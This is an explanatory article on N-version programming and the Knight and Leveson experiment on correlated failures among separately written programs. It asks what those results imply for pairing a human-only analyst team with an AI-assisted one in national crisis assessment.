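# What correlated failures in N-version programming imply about human-only analysis alongside AI

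## What is N-version programming, and what does it have to do with human analysts?

N-version programming is a method of building software that keeps giving correct answers when part of it is wrong. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another. The finished programs run side by side on the same input, and a voting routine passes on the answer most of them give. N is the number of programs. Engineers developed the method in the 1970s and have applied it in railway signalling, aircraft flight control and reactor protection, where a single wrong output can kill people.

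A government that relies on AI to assess a crisis might also keep a team of analysts who work without AI, so that each group can catch the other's mistakes. Like N-version programming, this arrangement rests on the assumption that people who work separately will make different mistakes. Software engineers have tested that assumption in experiments since the 1980s.

### From spare circuits to spare programs

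The method comes from hardware. A circuit can fail because a part wears out or is damaged, but this seldom happens to two copies at once. Designers therefore install three copies, feed them the same signals and take the majority output. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy.

Tripling a program in the same way does not protect against its bugs, because software has no parts to wear out. Avizienis (1990) explained in *Software Fault Tolerance* that software faults are design faults, which arise when somebody makes a mistake or overlooks something while specifying, writing or changing the program, and that copying the program copies these faults too. Algirdas Avizienis began work on the problem at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975. The answer he and Liming Chen set out in 1977 and 1978 was to have each program in the set written from scratch by different people.

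The principle is much older than computer programs. Dionysius Lardner, in an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engines that Avizienis quotes, recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", meaning people, preferably by different methods. The practice already existed. Swade recounts in *Automatic Computation* that in 1821 Babbage and John Herschel checked astronomical tables that two human computers had worked out separately, and that the discrepancies dismayed Babbage and made him wish for a machine.

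A discrepancy shows that someone made a mistake, but agreement is harder to interpret because both people may have made the same one. In the same period, two people separately computed a star catalogue for the Astronomical Society, and both got exactly the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei. A third man examined the catalogue without noticing the error. Francis Baily, the astronomer who finally became suspicious, made the same error when he first tried to recompute the figure.

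Avizienis and his group tried to prevent shared mistakes by controlling how the teams worked. In their scheme, a coordinating team writes the specification, which should state what the program must do without hinting at how to do it. The programming teams may not communicate with one another. They send written questions to the coordinators, who keep the correspondence so that they can later search it for what Avizienis calls a "fault leak", a route by which one mistake could have reached two teams. Possible routes include a casual conversation, a flawed manual or a faulty compiler (the tool that translates source code into something a machine can run). The coordinators may also require the teams to use different algorithms, languages or tools, or recruit people with different training. This is called forced diversity, and it is meant to make different cases hard for different teams.

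### One vote among three programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs, called versions, to the same specification. For example, three versions, A, B and C, might each calculate the angle of an aircraft's wing flaps. All three receive the same input, called a case, which consists of an airspeed and a lever position. A and C return 15 degrees, but B returns 51 because its team mishandled one combination of readings. A voter compares the three numbers, allowing for small rounding differences, and sends 15 to the motors because two versions agree on it. The flaw in B's code is a fault, and on this case it caused a failure, meaning a wrong answer or no answer. The vote masked the failure without anyone needing to know the right angle beforehand.

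Now suppose that A and B both fail on that case. If they return different wrong numbers, no two answers match and the system must fall back on some other rule. If both return 51, the voter does exactly what it did before: it finds a matching pair, sends the wrong angle to the motors and discards the one correct answer. Either way this is a coincident failure, a case on which two or more channels fail. (Channel is the wider word, for any person, team or system that produces its own answer to a question that others also answer.)

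Adjudication is the step in which a rule or a person turns several answers into one decision. Majority voting is one such rule. The recovery block, which grew out of work that Brian Randell began at Newcastle in 1970, uses a purpose-built test instead. One program runs first, and the test checks whether its answer is acceptable. A second program runs only if the first answer fails.

Some early systems ran only two versions, which can reveal a disagreement but not settle it, and switched to a safe state when the versions disagreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran on different microprocessors. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected itself after a fixed delay and the aircraft flew on with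 backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

### What independence would buy

The method is attractive because the failure probabilities of independent channels multiply. Suppose that channels A and B each fail on 1 case in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1/100 × 1/100 of the cases, or 1 in 10,000. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Two programs that each fail on 1 demand in 100 would meet that requirement if their failures were independent and either one alone could shut the reactor down.

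A majority vote among three versions gains a little less. It fails when at least two versions fail, and if each fails independently with probability p, the probability of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. When p is 0.01, this is about 3 in 10,000, still less than a thirtieth of the failure rate of a single version. The gain disappears when p reaches one half, and above that the vote fails more often than a single version would.

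A program with a bug will fail on the same cases every time until someone repairs the code. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still speak of its probability of failure, because nobody can predict exactly which cases will come up in use. Each program has a fixed set of cases that it gets wrong, called its failure set, and its probability of failure is the combined probability of those cases.

Two versions fail together on the cases that lie in both failure sets, so the probability of a joint failure depends on how much the sets overlap. Suppose each version fails with probability 0.01. If the sets have no cases in common, the versions never fail together. If the sets are identical, both versions fail on 1 case in 100, and the second adds nothing. Independent failures fall between these extremes, with an overlap of probability 0.0001, but having two teams work separately does not guarantee that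 amount of overlap.

Versions A and B fail independently if P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails). B's chance of failing on a case is then 1 in 100 whether or not A has failed on it. Even without independence, the probability that both fail is P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails). Suppose A tends to fail on hard cases, and B fails on 30 per cent of the cases A fails on. Both then fail on 3 cases in 1,000, thirty times the 1 in 10,000 that independence predicts. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this ratio the dependency factor. A value of 1 fits independence. Values below 1 are also possible, and are better because they mean the versions tend to fail on different cases.

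### Working apart and failing apart

In ordinary speech, "independent" can mean that teams worked without communicating or that their programs' failures are statistically independent, which only a count of failures can establish. Bishop distinguishes the two. He describes a modest assumption behind N-version programming, that separate teams will produce different faults and so make coincident failures less likely, and a much stronger one, that multiplying the versions' failure probabilities gives the probability that they fail together.

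Avizienis's founding conjecture was modest. He expected separate programming efforts to greatly reduce the chance of identical faults, but he did not say by how much. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody can test a phrase like "low probability", whereas statistical independence has an exact meaning and some practitioners were already assuming it. They also pointed out that a voter compares the programs' outputs, not their faults. Two unrelated bugs therefore do as much harm as one shared bug if they cause failures on the same case.

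Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper lists the considerable savings in money and effort that advocates hoped for if the stronger assumption held. Each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Testers could run enormous numbers of cases and treat agreement between two versions as a sign of correctness, instead of working out the right answers themselves. One suggestion was even to buy software by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

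Knight and Leveson suspected that people solving a hard intellectual problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone, because some parts of the problem are harder than others for nearly everyone. They tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently, and rejected the hypothesis that they did. Later theory formalized the suspicion by defining difficulty as the probability that a randomly chosen channel of a given kind fails on a given case.

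### An AI-assisted channel and a human-only one

The proposed safeguard would apply the idea of separate versions to assessment in a national crisis. One group of analysts, the AI-assisted channel, would use language models or other AI systems to answer a question, such as whether a neighbour's troop movements are an exercise or the start of an invasion. A second group, the human-only channel, would answer the same question without AI. If the answers conflict, officials know that at least one channel is wrong and can look again before they act. Because two conflicting answers cannot produce a majority, a person must judge them on their merits, which is closer to Randell's acceptance test than to a vote.

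The AI-assisted half is easy to imagine. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), examines how British officials should receive "AI-enriched intelligence", which it defines as insights derived partly or wholly from machine learning analysis or generative AI. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that the traditional cycle of collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating information cannot keep pace with today's volume of data, and calls for a framework that makes full use of AI alongside people. As these tools enter routine work, an agency that wants analysts to work without them will have to arrange that deliberately.

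No explicit published proposal for a standing human-only channel in military or intelligence use has turned up, let alone one that cites the software experiments, though one may well exist. But some published work gives reasons that would support such a channel. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems which reduce people's mental load also tempt them to hand over judgement they ought to keep, a tendency known as automation bias. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which benchmarks language models for military decision-making, adds that operators may defer to outputs they do not understand, that growing reliance may erode their critical skills, and that faster decision cycles leave less time to deliberate.

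If these worries are sound, a person who reviews an AI system's assessment may not be a reliable check on it, because the reviewer starts from the system's answer. A team that has never seen that answer avoids this problem and keeps using its skills. This is an inference from the two works, however. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* instead recommends better benchmarks, so that operators know a model's limits and biases before they weigh its suggestions.

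Some authors would instead have AI do at least part of the challenging. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that in a crisis an AI assistant could question leaders' assumptions and "red team" their preferred strategies (attack them as an adversary would), but it acknowledged that AI might also make groupthink worse. The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* proposes that people and AI systems work together to search draft technology policies for weaknesses that hostile states could exploit.

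The wargame in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) comes closer to having two separate channels. A human-led team and an AI system each played the American National Security Council in a Taiwan Strait crisis. The team playing China backed down when it faced the human-led council. When it faced the AI council, which signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, it decided to attack the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. The two councils evidently behaved differently, but a wargame has no correct answers to score them against, and one crisis cannot show how often both would misread another. The AI council also ignored some questions, a weakness of 2024 systems that may not persist.

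The link between programs and analysts is therefore an analogy. Versions correspond to channels, the common specification to the common question and whatever evidence both channels receive, and the voter to the official who has to choose. Avizienis himself suggested a similar comparison when he listed airliner cockpit crews and surgical teams among the human uses of diversity. The analogy cannot provide a failure rate for analysts. But the software experiments show what separation achieved where researchers could count the failures, and they give us reason to ask whether a human-only channel that works separately from the other channel also fails independently of it.

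## What did Knight and Leveson do, and what did they find?

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test the assumption that programs written separately will fail independently. Two earlier projects could not settle the matter because the researchers treated an answer as correct whenever their two versions agreed on it, so they could not detect a mistake that both versions made. In other work, John Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults in one study, and J. R. Taylor reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. But a list of shared faults does not show how often versions fail together, or whether they do so more often than they would by chance. Measuring that requires many versions, a very large number of test cases and a trustworthy answer to each case.

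Knight worked at the University of Virginia and Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. Students in advanced computer science classes wrote 27 versions of one program, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. Knight and Leveson presented their first results at a conference in July 1985 and published the full journal paper in January 1986.

### A program that decides whether to launch

The task was to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, a problem originally from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and checks 15 geometric conditions to decide whether the echoes come from a threatening object. One condition holds if two consecutive points are farther apart than a given length. Another holds if three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius, and another if three consecutive points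 form an angle that differs from 180 degrees by more than a given margin.

The lengths, radii and margins change from case to case, as does a table that specifies which conditions to combine and whether both must hold or only one. The program uses these combinations to fill in a 15-by-15 grid of true-or-false values, then reduces the grid to a list of 15 values. It issues the launch signal only if all 15 are true. A version had to get all 241 values right, counting the 225 in the grid, the 15 in the list and the final decision.

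The Research Triangle Institute had already used the same problem in a study with three versions, and had found unexpected ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson used that experience to rewrite the specification before giving it to their students.

### The students and their instructions

Of the 26 programmers who filled in a questionnaire, 14 were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Twenty-one had less than a year of programming experience outside their degree programmes, and two had more than five years. Critics later disputed whether such a group can represent professional engineers. Students spent an average of about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging and testing it. The finished versions were between 327 and 1,004 lines long.

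The researchers explained the aims of the experiment and told the students not to discuss the project among themselves. The students could consult any reference source, because the task requires some geometry and because two companies writing versions of a commercial product might well use the same textbook. They had to write in Pascal with the compiler chosen for their university, but could use any development method. They emailed their questions about the specification, and if a question exposed a general flaw in it, the reply went to all the programmers.

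The students wrote their programs separately, with no contact about the project, but nobody steered them towards different algorithms or languages, so any variety in their approaches arose on its own.

Each student also received a function that compares two decimal numbers to six significant digits, and was told to use it for all such comparisons. In the Research Triangle Institute study, versions that did equivalent arithmetic in a different order had produced slightly different numbers, so some wrongly appeared to have failed. The common function prevented these false alarms, but it also contributed to one of the shared faults described below.

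The students had 15 sample inputs with expected outputs for debugging. Once a student considered a program finished, it had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of cases for each program, because a single set would have tended to filter the same faults out of every version.

A test of this length catches programs that fail often but can miss rare faults. A program that fails on 1 random case in 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of passing all 200 cases. In their later reply to critics, Knight and Leveson explained that they had kept the test short on purpose. The test was meant to confirm that a version was fit for the experiment while its author was still available, and a much longer one might have removed the faults they wanted to study.

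### One million cases and a "gold" program

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 versions on the same one million test cases. A program generated the radar echoes and other inputs at random, following a pattern of use that people at Boeing considered realistic. Each case represented an unusual event on the radar, such as a new object entering the field of view. Knight and Leveson calculated that if one such event occurred every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

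Because nobody could work out a million answers by hand, the researchers checked every version's answers against those of a twenty-eighth program, which they called the gold program. It came from the Research Triangle Institute study, where it had run on several million cases. The Virginia team translated it from Fortran into Pascal and then reviewed it again.

The gold program could still have contained a mistake. If it shared a fault with all 27 versions, the comparison would have missed those failures, and the true number of coincident failures would be higher than reported. A mistake in the gold program alone would have made all 27 versions appear to fail on the same case, but no case had more than eight failures.

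A version failed on a case if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's, or if it crashed on an illegal operation such as taking the square root of a negative number. This definition is strict because a wrong value counted as a failure even if the version still reached the right launch decision, which is the only output that would matter to a real interceptor.

### Reliable versions, shared failures

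Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed in a million cases. Twenty-three gave fully correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and the worst, version 22, did so on 99.03 per cent. The average failure rate was 7 cases in 10,000. The students who estimated their own programs' reliability gave figures from 75 to 100 per cent, with a median of 95, and most of the programs did better than estimated.

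Twenty-one versions therefore failed at least once. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, gives the number as 24, but the original table of failures has 21 entries above zero.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Exactly two failed on 551 of these cases, three on 343, four on 242, five on 73, six on 32 and seven on 12. Eight of the 27 versions failed together on two cases, which Knight and Leveson found surprising.

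Most failures still occurred on cases that every other version got right. The 27 versions failed 18,962 times in total, and about 3,800 of those failures, or one in five, fell on a case that at least one other version also got wrong. Version 22 alone produced more than half of all the failures.

### How the test for independence works

Even if versions fail independently, some will fail on the same case by chance. Version 3 failed on 2,297 of the million cases and version 22 on 9,656, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on about 22 cases (2,297 × 9,656 / 1,000,000). The 1,255 coincident failures are therefore evidence against independence only if 27 independent versions would be expected to produce fewer.

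The calculation begins with each version's failure probability, which Knight and Leveson estimated from its failure count. Version 8 failed 323 times, so its probability p₈ is 0.000323. If all the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given case is the product of their chances of success:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

With the published counts, P₀ comes to about 0.981165.

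Next comes the probability that exactly one version fails. For version 1 to fail alone, it must fail while the other 26 succeed. The probability of this is P₀ with the factor (1 − p₁) taken out and p₁ put in its place, or P₀p₁/(1 − p₁). Adding up the same expression for all 27 versions gives

P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)

which is about 0.018708. Whatever remains is the probability that more than one version fails:

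Pmore = 1 − P₀ − P₁ ≈ 0.000127

If the versions had failed independently, a million cases would have produced about 127 coincident failures. The observed number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the original data, also gives 127 as the expected figure.

The last step is to ask whether luck could account for the gap. If each case has probability Pmore of producing a coincident failure, the number of such cases in n trials follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution that describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Its mean is nPmore, and its standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from the mean, is the square root of nPmore(1 − Pmore). Here that is about 11. With K for the observed number of coincident failures, the test statistic is

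z = (K − nPmore) / √(nPmore(1 − Pmore))

The z statistic measures the gap between the observed and expected numbers of coincident failures in standard deviations. Knight and Leveson obtained z = 100.51, which corresponds to an expected count of about 126. The published failure counts give 126.8 and a z of about 100.2, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. At their chosen 99 per cent confidence level, any z above 2.33 was enough to reject independence, a threshold that about 153 coincident failures would have reached.

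The formula uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which is less accurate when the probabilities are close to zero, as they are here. Shape of Code points this out but adds that it makes no difference when the observed and expected counts are so far apart.

The model also treats each version as equally likely to fail on every case. Knight and Leveson considered this reasonable because they generated the cases at random and did not know beforehand where the faults lay. Independence was the only other assumption they could see that might be wrong.

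The z of 100 is so large partly because the experiment included so many cases. With a hundredth as many cases and the same proportions, z would have been about 10. The ratio of observed to expected coincident failures, about ten, does not depend on the number of cases in this way, so it is a better measure than z of how strongly the failures were related.

There is an even larger discrepancy within that overall ratio. The same failure counts also give the expected number of cases on which one version, two versions or a larger group would fail if the versions failed independently.

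| Versions failing on the same case | Cases expected if failures were independent | Cases observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | 0.5 | 704 |

If the versions had failed independently, there would have been only a little more than a one-in-three chance of three or more failing on the same case even once in the whole experiment. This happened on 704 cases. The first row shows about 2,400 more cases than expected on which every version was right. The total number of failures was the same as in the model, but they were concentrated on fewer cases.

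The disproportion is even greater without version 22, which failed so much more often than the others that it might seem to distort the result. The other 26 versions would produce about 38 coincident failures by chance. Every case on which three or more versions failed would still have at least two failures without version 22, so at least 704 coincident failures would remain, more than eighteen times the expected number.

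### Versions 8 and 20

Students who take the same classes might make the same mistakes because they learned the same things. To see whether this explained the overlap, Knight and Leveson counted the coincident failures of every pair with one version from Virginia and one from Irvine. Of the 90 such pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 36 failed together on at least one case.

The most striking overlap was between versions 8 and 20. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 on which version 8 failed. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 323 × 936 / 1,000,000, or about 0.3. Version 20's overall failure probability was 0.000936, but its failure probability given that version 8 failed was 1.

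Other pairs ranged from nearly complete overlap to none.

| Virginia version (failures) | Irvine version (failures) | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 (71) | 14 (1,368) | 0.1 | 71 |
| 3 (2,297) | 25 (97) | 0.2 | 94 |
| 3 (2,297) | 22 (9,656) | 22 | 52 |
| 6 (1,149) | 22 (9,656) | 11 | 15 |
| 3 (2,297) | 24 (260) | 0.6 | 0 |

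The last two rows are what you would expect from independent versions. Dependence was therefore very strong in some pairs and absent in others, and you can't tell which from the failure rates alone. Version 20 was right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so an engineer looking for a backup to version 8 would have had good reason to choose it, but it would have failed in every case where version 8 did.

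The same could happen with a human-only channel. A good overall record would not show how often its analysts are right on the cases that the AI-assisted channel gets wrong, which are the cases where officials would want a second opinion. The analogy is limited because the counts for versions 8 and 20 do not show whether the two versions gave the same wrong answer or different ones. If the answers differed, comparing them would at least have revealed that something was wrong.

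### The faults behind the failures

The test for independence uses only the programs' outputs, but the researchers also searched the code and found 45 faults that had caused the failures. They counted each piece of code that caused failures as a separate fault, so a student who made the same mistake in two similar conditions had two faults.

The number of faults in a version was a poor guide to how often it failed, because some faults affect far more cases than others. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, whereas version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study that mapped where some of these faults caused failures, by varying two of a program's inputs over a fine grid and holding the rest fixed. The failures formed solid patches in which the program was wrong at every point tested. One patch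 showed up on a grid with points 0.2 apart. To map another, the researchers had to space the points a millionth apart, and random tests will seldom land on a patch that small.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. The 1986 paper describes two of these shared faults and two that were not shared.

The first shared fault was in how programs compared angles. Several conditions require the program to compute an angle and compare it with a limit. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the comparison function compared only six significant digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. For example, angles of 179.98 and 179.99 degrees differ at that precision, but both cosines round to −1.00000, so the function would treat them as equal.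 Each of the four versions gave a different result from the gold program in between 71 and 206 such borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis.

Four people shared this misconception, but it caused more than one version to fail on the same case only eight times.

The second shared fault caused many more failures. The program has to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and one way is to check the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 degrees, with both other points on the same side, or 180 degrees, with one on either side. More than one programmer handled one of these possibilities and forgot the other. This made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the oversight interacted differently with the rest of each program. But the first version also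 failed in all 37 of those cases.

The two unshared faults look like ordinary slips. In one, a programmer wrote a function that was supposed to return a value but didn't set that value on one path through the code. On that path, the function returned whatever was in that part of the computer's memory, which was sometimes acceptable and sometimes not. The compilers did not check for this omission, which caused 607 failures.

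The other slip was a wrong index in a line of code that should have passed the coordinates of three points, i, j and k, to another routine. For the second point, the programmer supplied the horizontal position of j but the vertical position of i, so the routine worked with a point that was not in the data. The fault made that version fail 1,297 times. Wrong indices occurred in several versions, but Knight and Leveson classed this fault as uncorrelated. They were surprised that such a basic error, in a program that constantly uses arrays, caused so few failures.

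The four examples suggest that the unshared faults came mostly from carelessness and the shared ones from misunderstanding. The 1986 paper calls the shared faults "far more obscure" in general. But four examples are too few to prove such a pattern, and the later, fuller analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, complicates it. They confirmed that some programmers made equivalent logical errors, but found that in other cases apparently different errors also caused versions to fail together.

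In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, Virginia and Irvine. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a version with several faults that also appeared in other programmers' versions.

### What the authors concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent errors "does not hold" for the particular problem they had used, and they rejected the model based on it at the 99 per cent confidence level. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and said that others would have to run similar experiments before anyone could generalise. In their later reply, they insisted that their only conclusion had been that the assumption failed for this problem.

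Knight and Leveson also said explicitly that they had not shown N-version programming to be useless. Their result meant that an N-version system may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest. A designer might still reach the required reliability by using more versions, if the calculation allowed for coincident failures. Until more evidence was available, they advised against relying on the method in systems where a failure could endanger lives.

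The small size of the programs also limited the findings. Real-time systems can run to millions of lines, and many of their faults arise where components connect. An experiment with programs of at most about a thousand lines does not cover such faults. Knight and Leveson accepted that their findings applied only to duplicating small pieces of a large system. They still thought this was realistic, because few projects could afford to write an entire system two or three times and most would duplicate only the most critical functions.

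Knight and Leveson offered several possible reasons for the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or compilers and testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. A flawed specification could also mislead all the programmers, but they thought none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or error in the specification.

Whatever the reason, they concluded that it may not be effective to rely on chance to make separate teams' programs differ. Hardware designers instead search for ways redundant parts could fail together, then change the designs to remove those possibilities or make them less likely. Knight and Leveson suggested that software might need equivalent techniques, and warned that a simple solution might not exist.

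## Could the result be an artefact of the experiment?

Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, thought the 1986 result showed little about N-version programming. In papers and a doctoral thesis from the late 1980s, they argued that the programs failed together because of how Knight and Leveson had produced them. Knight and Leveson quoted the criticisms at length in a published reply and answered them point by point.

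### The case against the experiment

Avizienis took N-version programming to mean following his group's whole process, including its rules for specifications, isolation and questions to the coordinators. He thought researchers who left these out were testing their own improvised procedure. He said that Knight and Leveson's numbers measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers".

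The details of the experiment give the critics some support. Each student worked alone on a class project that lasted one term. The specification was six pages long and one student needed only 327 lines to satisfy it, so the critics saw little room for different solutions. Knight and Leveson imposed no common development method, and they accepted a program once it had passed 200 random cases, which Joseph considered far too few. Avizienis and Lyu conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. This is plausible for some of the faults. A reviewer who knew numerical analysis might well have caught the mistaken comparison of cosines in four of the programs.

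The critics also had their own study, which Avizienis, Lyu and Schutz ran with Honeywell and reported in 1987. Six teams of two each wrote a flight-control program in a different language from a 64-page specification. UCLA paid the programmers to work full time for twelve weeks in the summer, when they had no classes. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. Testing after acceptance exposed five more faults, including one identical pair, and code inspection exposed another six, all different. Avizienis and Lyu presented this as a major disagreement with the 1986 result. Kelly wrote in 1989 that the independence assumption could hold if developers followed best practice.

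### Identical faults and coincident failures

Knight and Leveson found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA-Honeywell group had tested for independence. The group had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same case. It also published no failure rates, which are needed to calculate how many joint failures to expect by chance.

The UCLA-Honeywell group also simulated only 1,000 cases of use. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs produced 1,255 coincident failures in a million cases. A random sample of 1,000 of those cases would contain about one coincident failure, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. Six programs of similar quality would produce even fewer. The UCLA-Honeywell study could easily have missed dependence as strong as that in Knight and Leveson's data.

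Even the count of identical faults is less reassuring than it looks. Two of the 82 faults found before acceptance were identical to each other, as were two of the 11 found afterwards. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they fit what you would expect if testing removed individual slips more readily than shared mistakes. If the later pair had gone unnoticed, an engineer who chose three of the six versions at random would have had a one-in-five chance of choosing both affected programs, which would have outvoted the third on any case that triggered the shared fault.

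### Were the programs poor or badly tested?

Knight and Leveson compared their data with four other university experiments.

| Experiment | Versions | Cases | Average failure rate of a version | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, UCLA | 7 | 32 | Not reported | Not tested |
| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 100 | 27 in 100 | Not tested |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 7 in 10,000 | Rejected |
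| UCLA-Honeywell | 6 | 1,000 | Not reported | Not tested |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 6 in 1,000 | Rejected |

The comparison with Kelly's programs may be unfair, as Knight and Leveson admitted, because Kelly may have chosen difficult cases on purpose. But nothing in the table suggests that their own programs were unusually bad. They contained an average of 1.6 faults each, compared with 1.8 in the UCLA-Honeywell versions after acceptance.

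Poor program quality is also an unlikely explanation for the result. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) drew on more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online programming competition. He found that failures were close to statistically independent when the programs were unreliable. If that holds more widely, worse programs would have made the failures in the 1986 experiment closer to independent.

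The objection about testing is harder to dismiss. Kelly argued that related faults turn up in versions that nobody has tested systematically. Knight and Leveson replied that every N-version experiment they knew of had found related faults, regardless of how the versions were tested. They also cited a study of eight versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggested this was because people who write tests probably overlook the same things as people who write programs.

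Other evidence favours Kelly, however. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes an extensive system test of twenty programs, very likely the NASA versions in the table. The testers found 61 distinct faults. Seven appeared in similar form in more than one program, and in as many as 14 of the twenty. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing detected them easily. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

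Careful testing can remove many shared faults, and Knight and Leveson's short acceptance test probably missed some that a commercial project would have caught. But the failures that remain after careful testing may still be correlated, because an ambiguous specification can mislead the testers as well as the programmers.

### What counts as a failure

Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. In his view, an N-version system fails only when several versions give similar wrong answers on the same case. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails when it produces no answer and one is needed. Otherwise, a programmer could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

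That answer is convincing for an aircraft that needs a control signal every fraction of a second, but less so for a system that can stop safely, or for officials who have time to look again when two assessments conflict.

Kelly and his co-authors had called it extreme to count a version as wrong whenever any of its 241 output values was wrong. Knight and Leveson therefore repeated the voting separately for each value, and reported results identical to their published ones. Each value is either true or false, so two programs that are wrong about the same value give the same wrong answer. The unchanged results suggest that programs that failed together usually shared at least one wrong value, on which they would have outvoted a correct program.

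### A longer specification

Avizienis and Lyu thought their larger flight-control problem offered more scope for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that both problems were tiny by industrial standards. A medium-sized program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. The UCLA-Honeywell version in Pascal had 1,288 lines, of which 491 were executable statements, and Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554 lines, excluding input and output code.

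They also argued that the longer UCLA-Honeywell specification left programmers less freedom. They had kept their own short by leaving out everything about algorithms. The UCLA-Honeywell specification prescribed exact algorithms for basic operations such as filters and limiters, and programmers generally coded the algorithms given as diagrams from top to bottom. Avizienis, Lyu and Schutz themselves concluded that they had overspecified part of the logic.

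The system also compared intermediate results and could restart a failed version with internal values from the others. This requires all versions to keep the same internal values, so the UCLA group proposed forbidding programmers to add their own.

Knight and Leveson concluded that the six designs were practically identical, and that it was therefore unsurprising that comparing the programs exposed few identical faults. But near-identical designs should also lead to more shared faults, and code inspection found none. Comparison alone could not have ruled them out, because it cannot expose a fault that all the programs share. A detailed specification may leave programmers fewer decisions to get wrong, but any mistake in the method it prescribes then reaches every version.

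Knight and Leveson saw no difference between the two experiments in how isolated the programmers were. They said their communication rules were the same as UCLA's, and that some of their programmers were also 3,000 miles apart and did not know one another.

### The NASA experiment

The best answer to the critics came from a new set of programs, written for an experiment sponsored by NASA's Langley Research Center. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reports that twenty teams of two worked from one specification under controlled conditions. Their programs processed raw data from a navigation instrument with more sensors than it needed. Each program had to work out which sensors had failed and estimate acceleration from the rest.

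*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) described the twenty versions, which sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. Knight and Kelly, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, were both co-authors. Knight and Leveson said that the development method was closely related to the one in the UCLA-Honeywell study. They also reported that the NASA group had collected the same type of data as they had and had also rejected independence.

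The failure counts appear in a NASA contractor report by Walker and Caglayan (1991), *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*. The twenty versions ran on 920,746 cases. Exactly one version failed on 53,933 cases, two failed on 21,173, and three or more failed on 372. Up to eight versions failed on the same case, as in the 1986 experiment.

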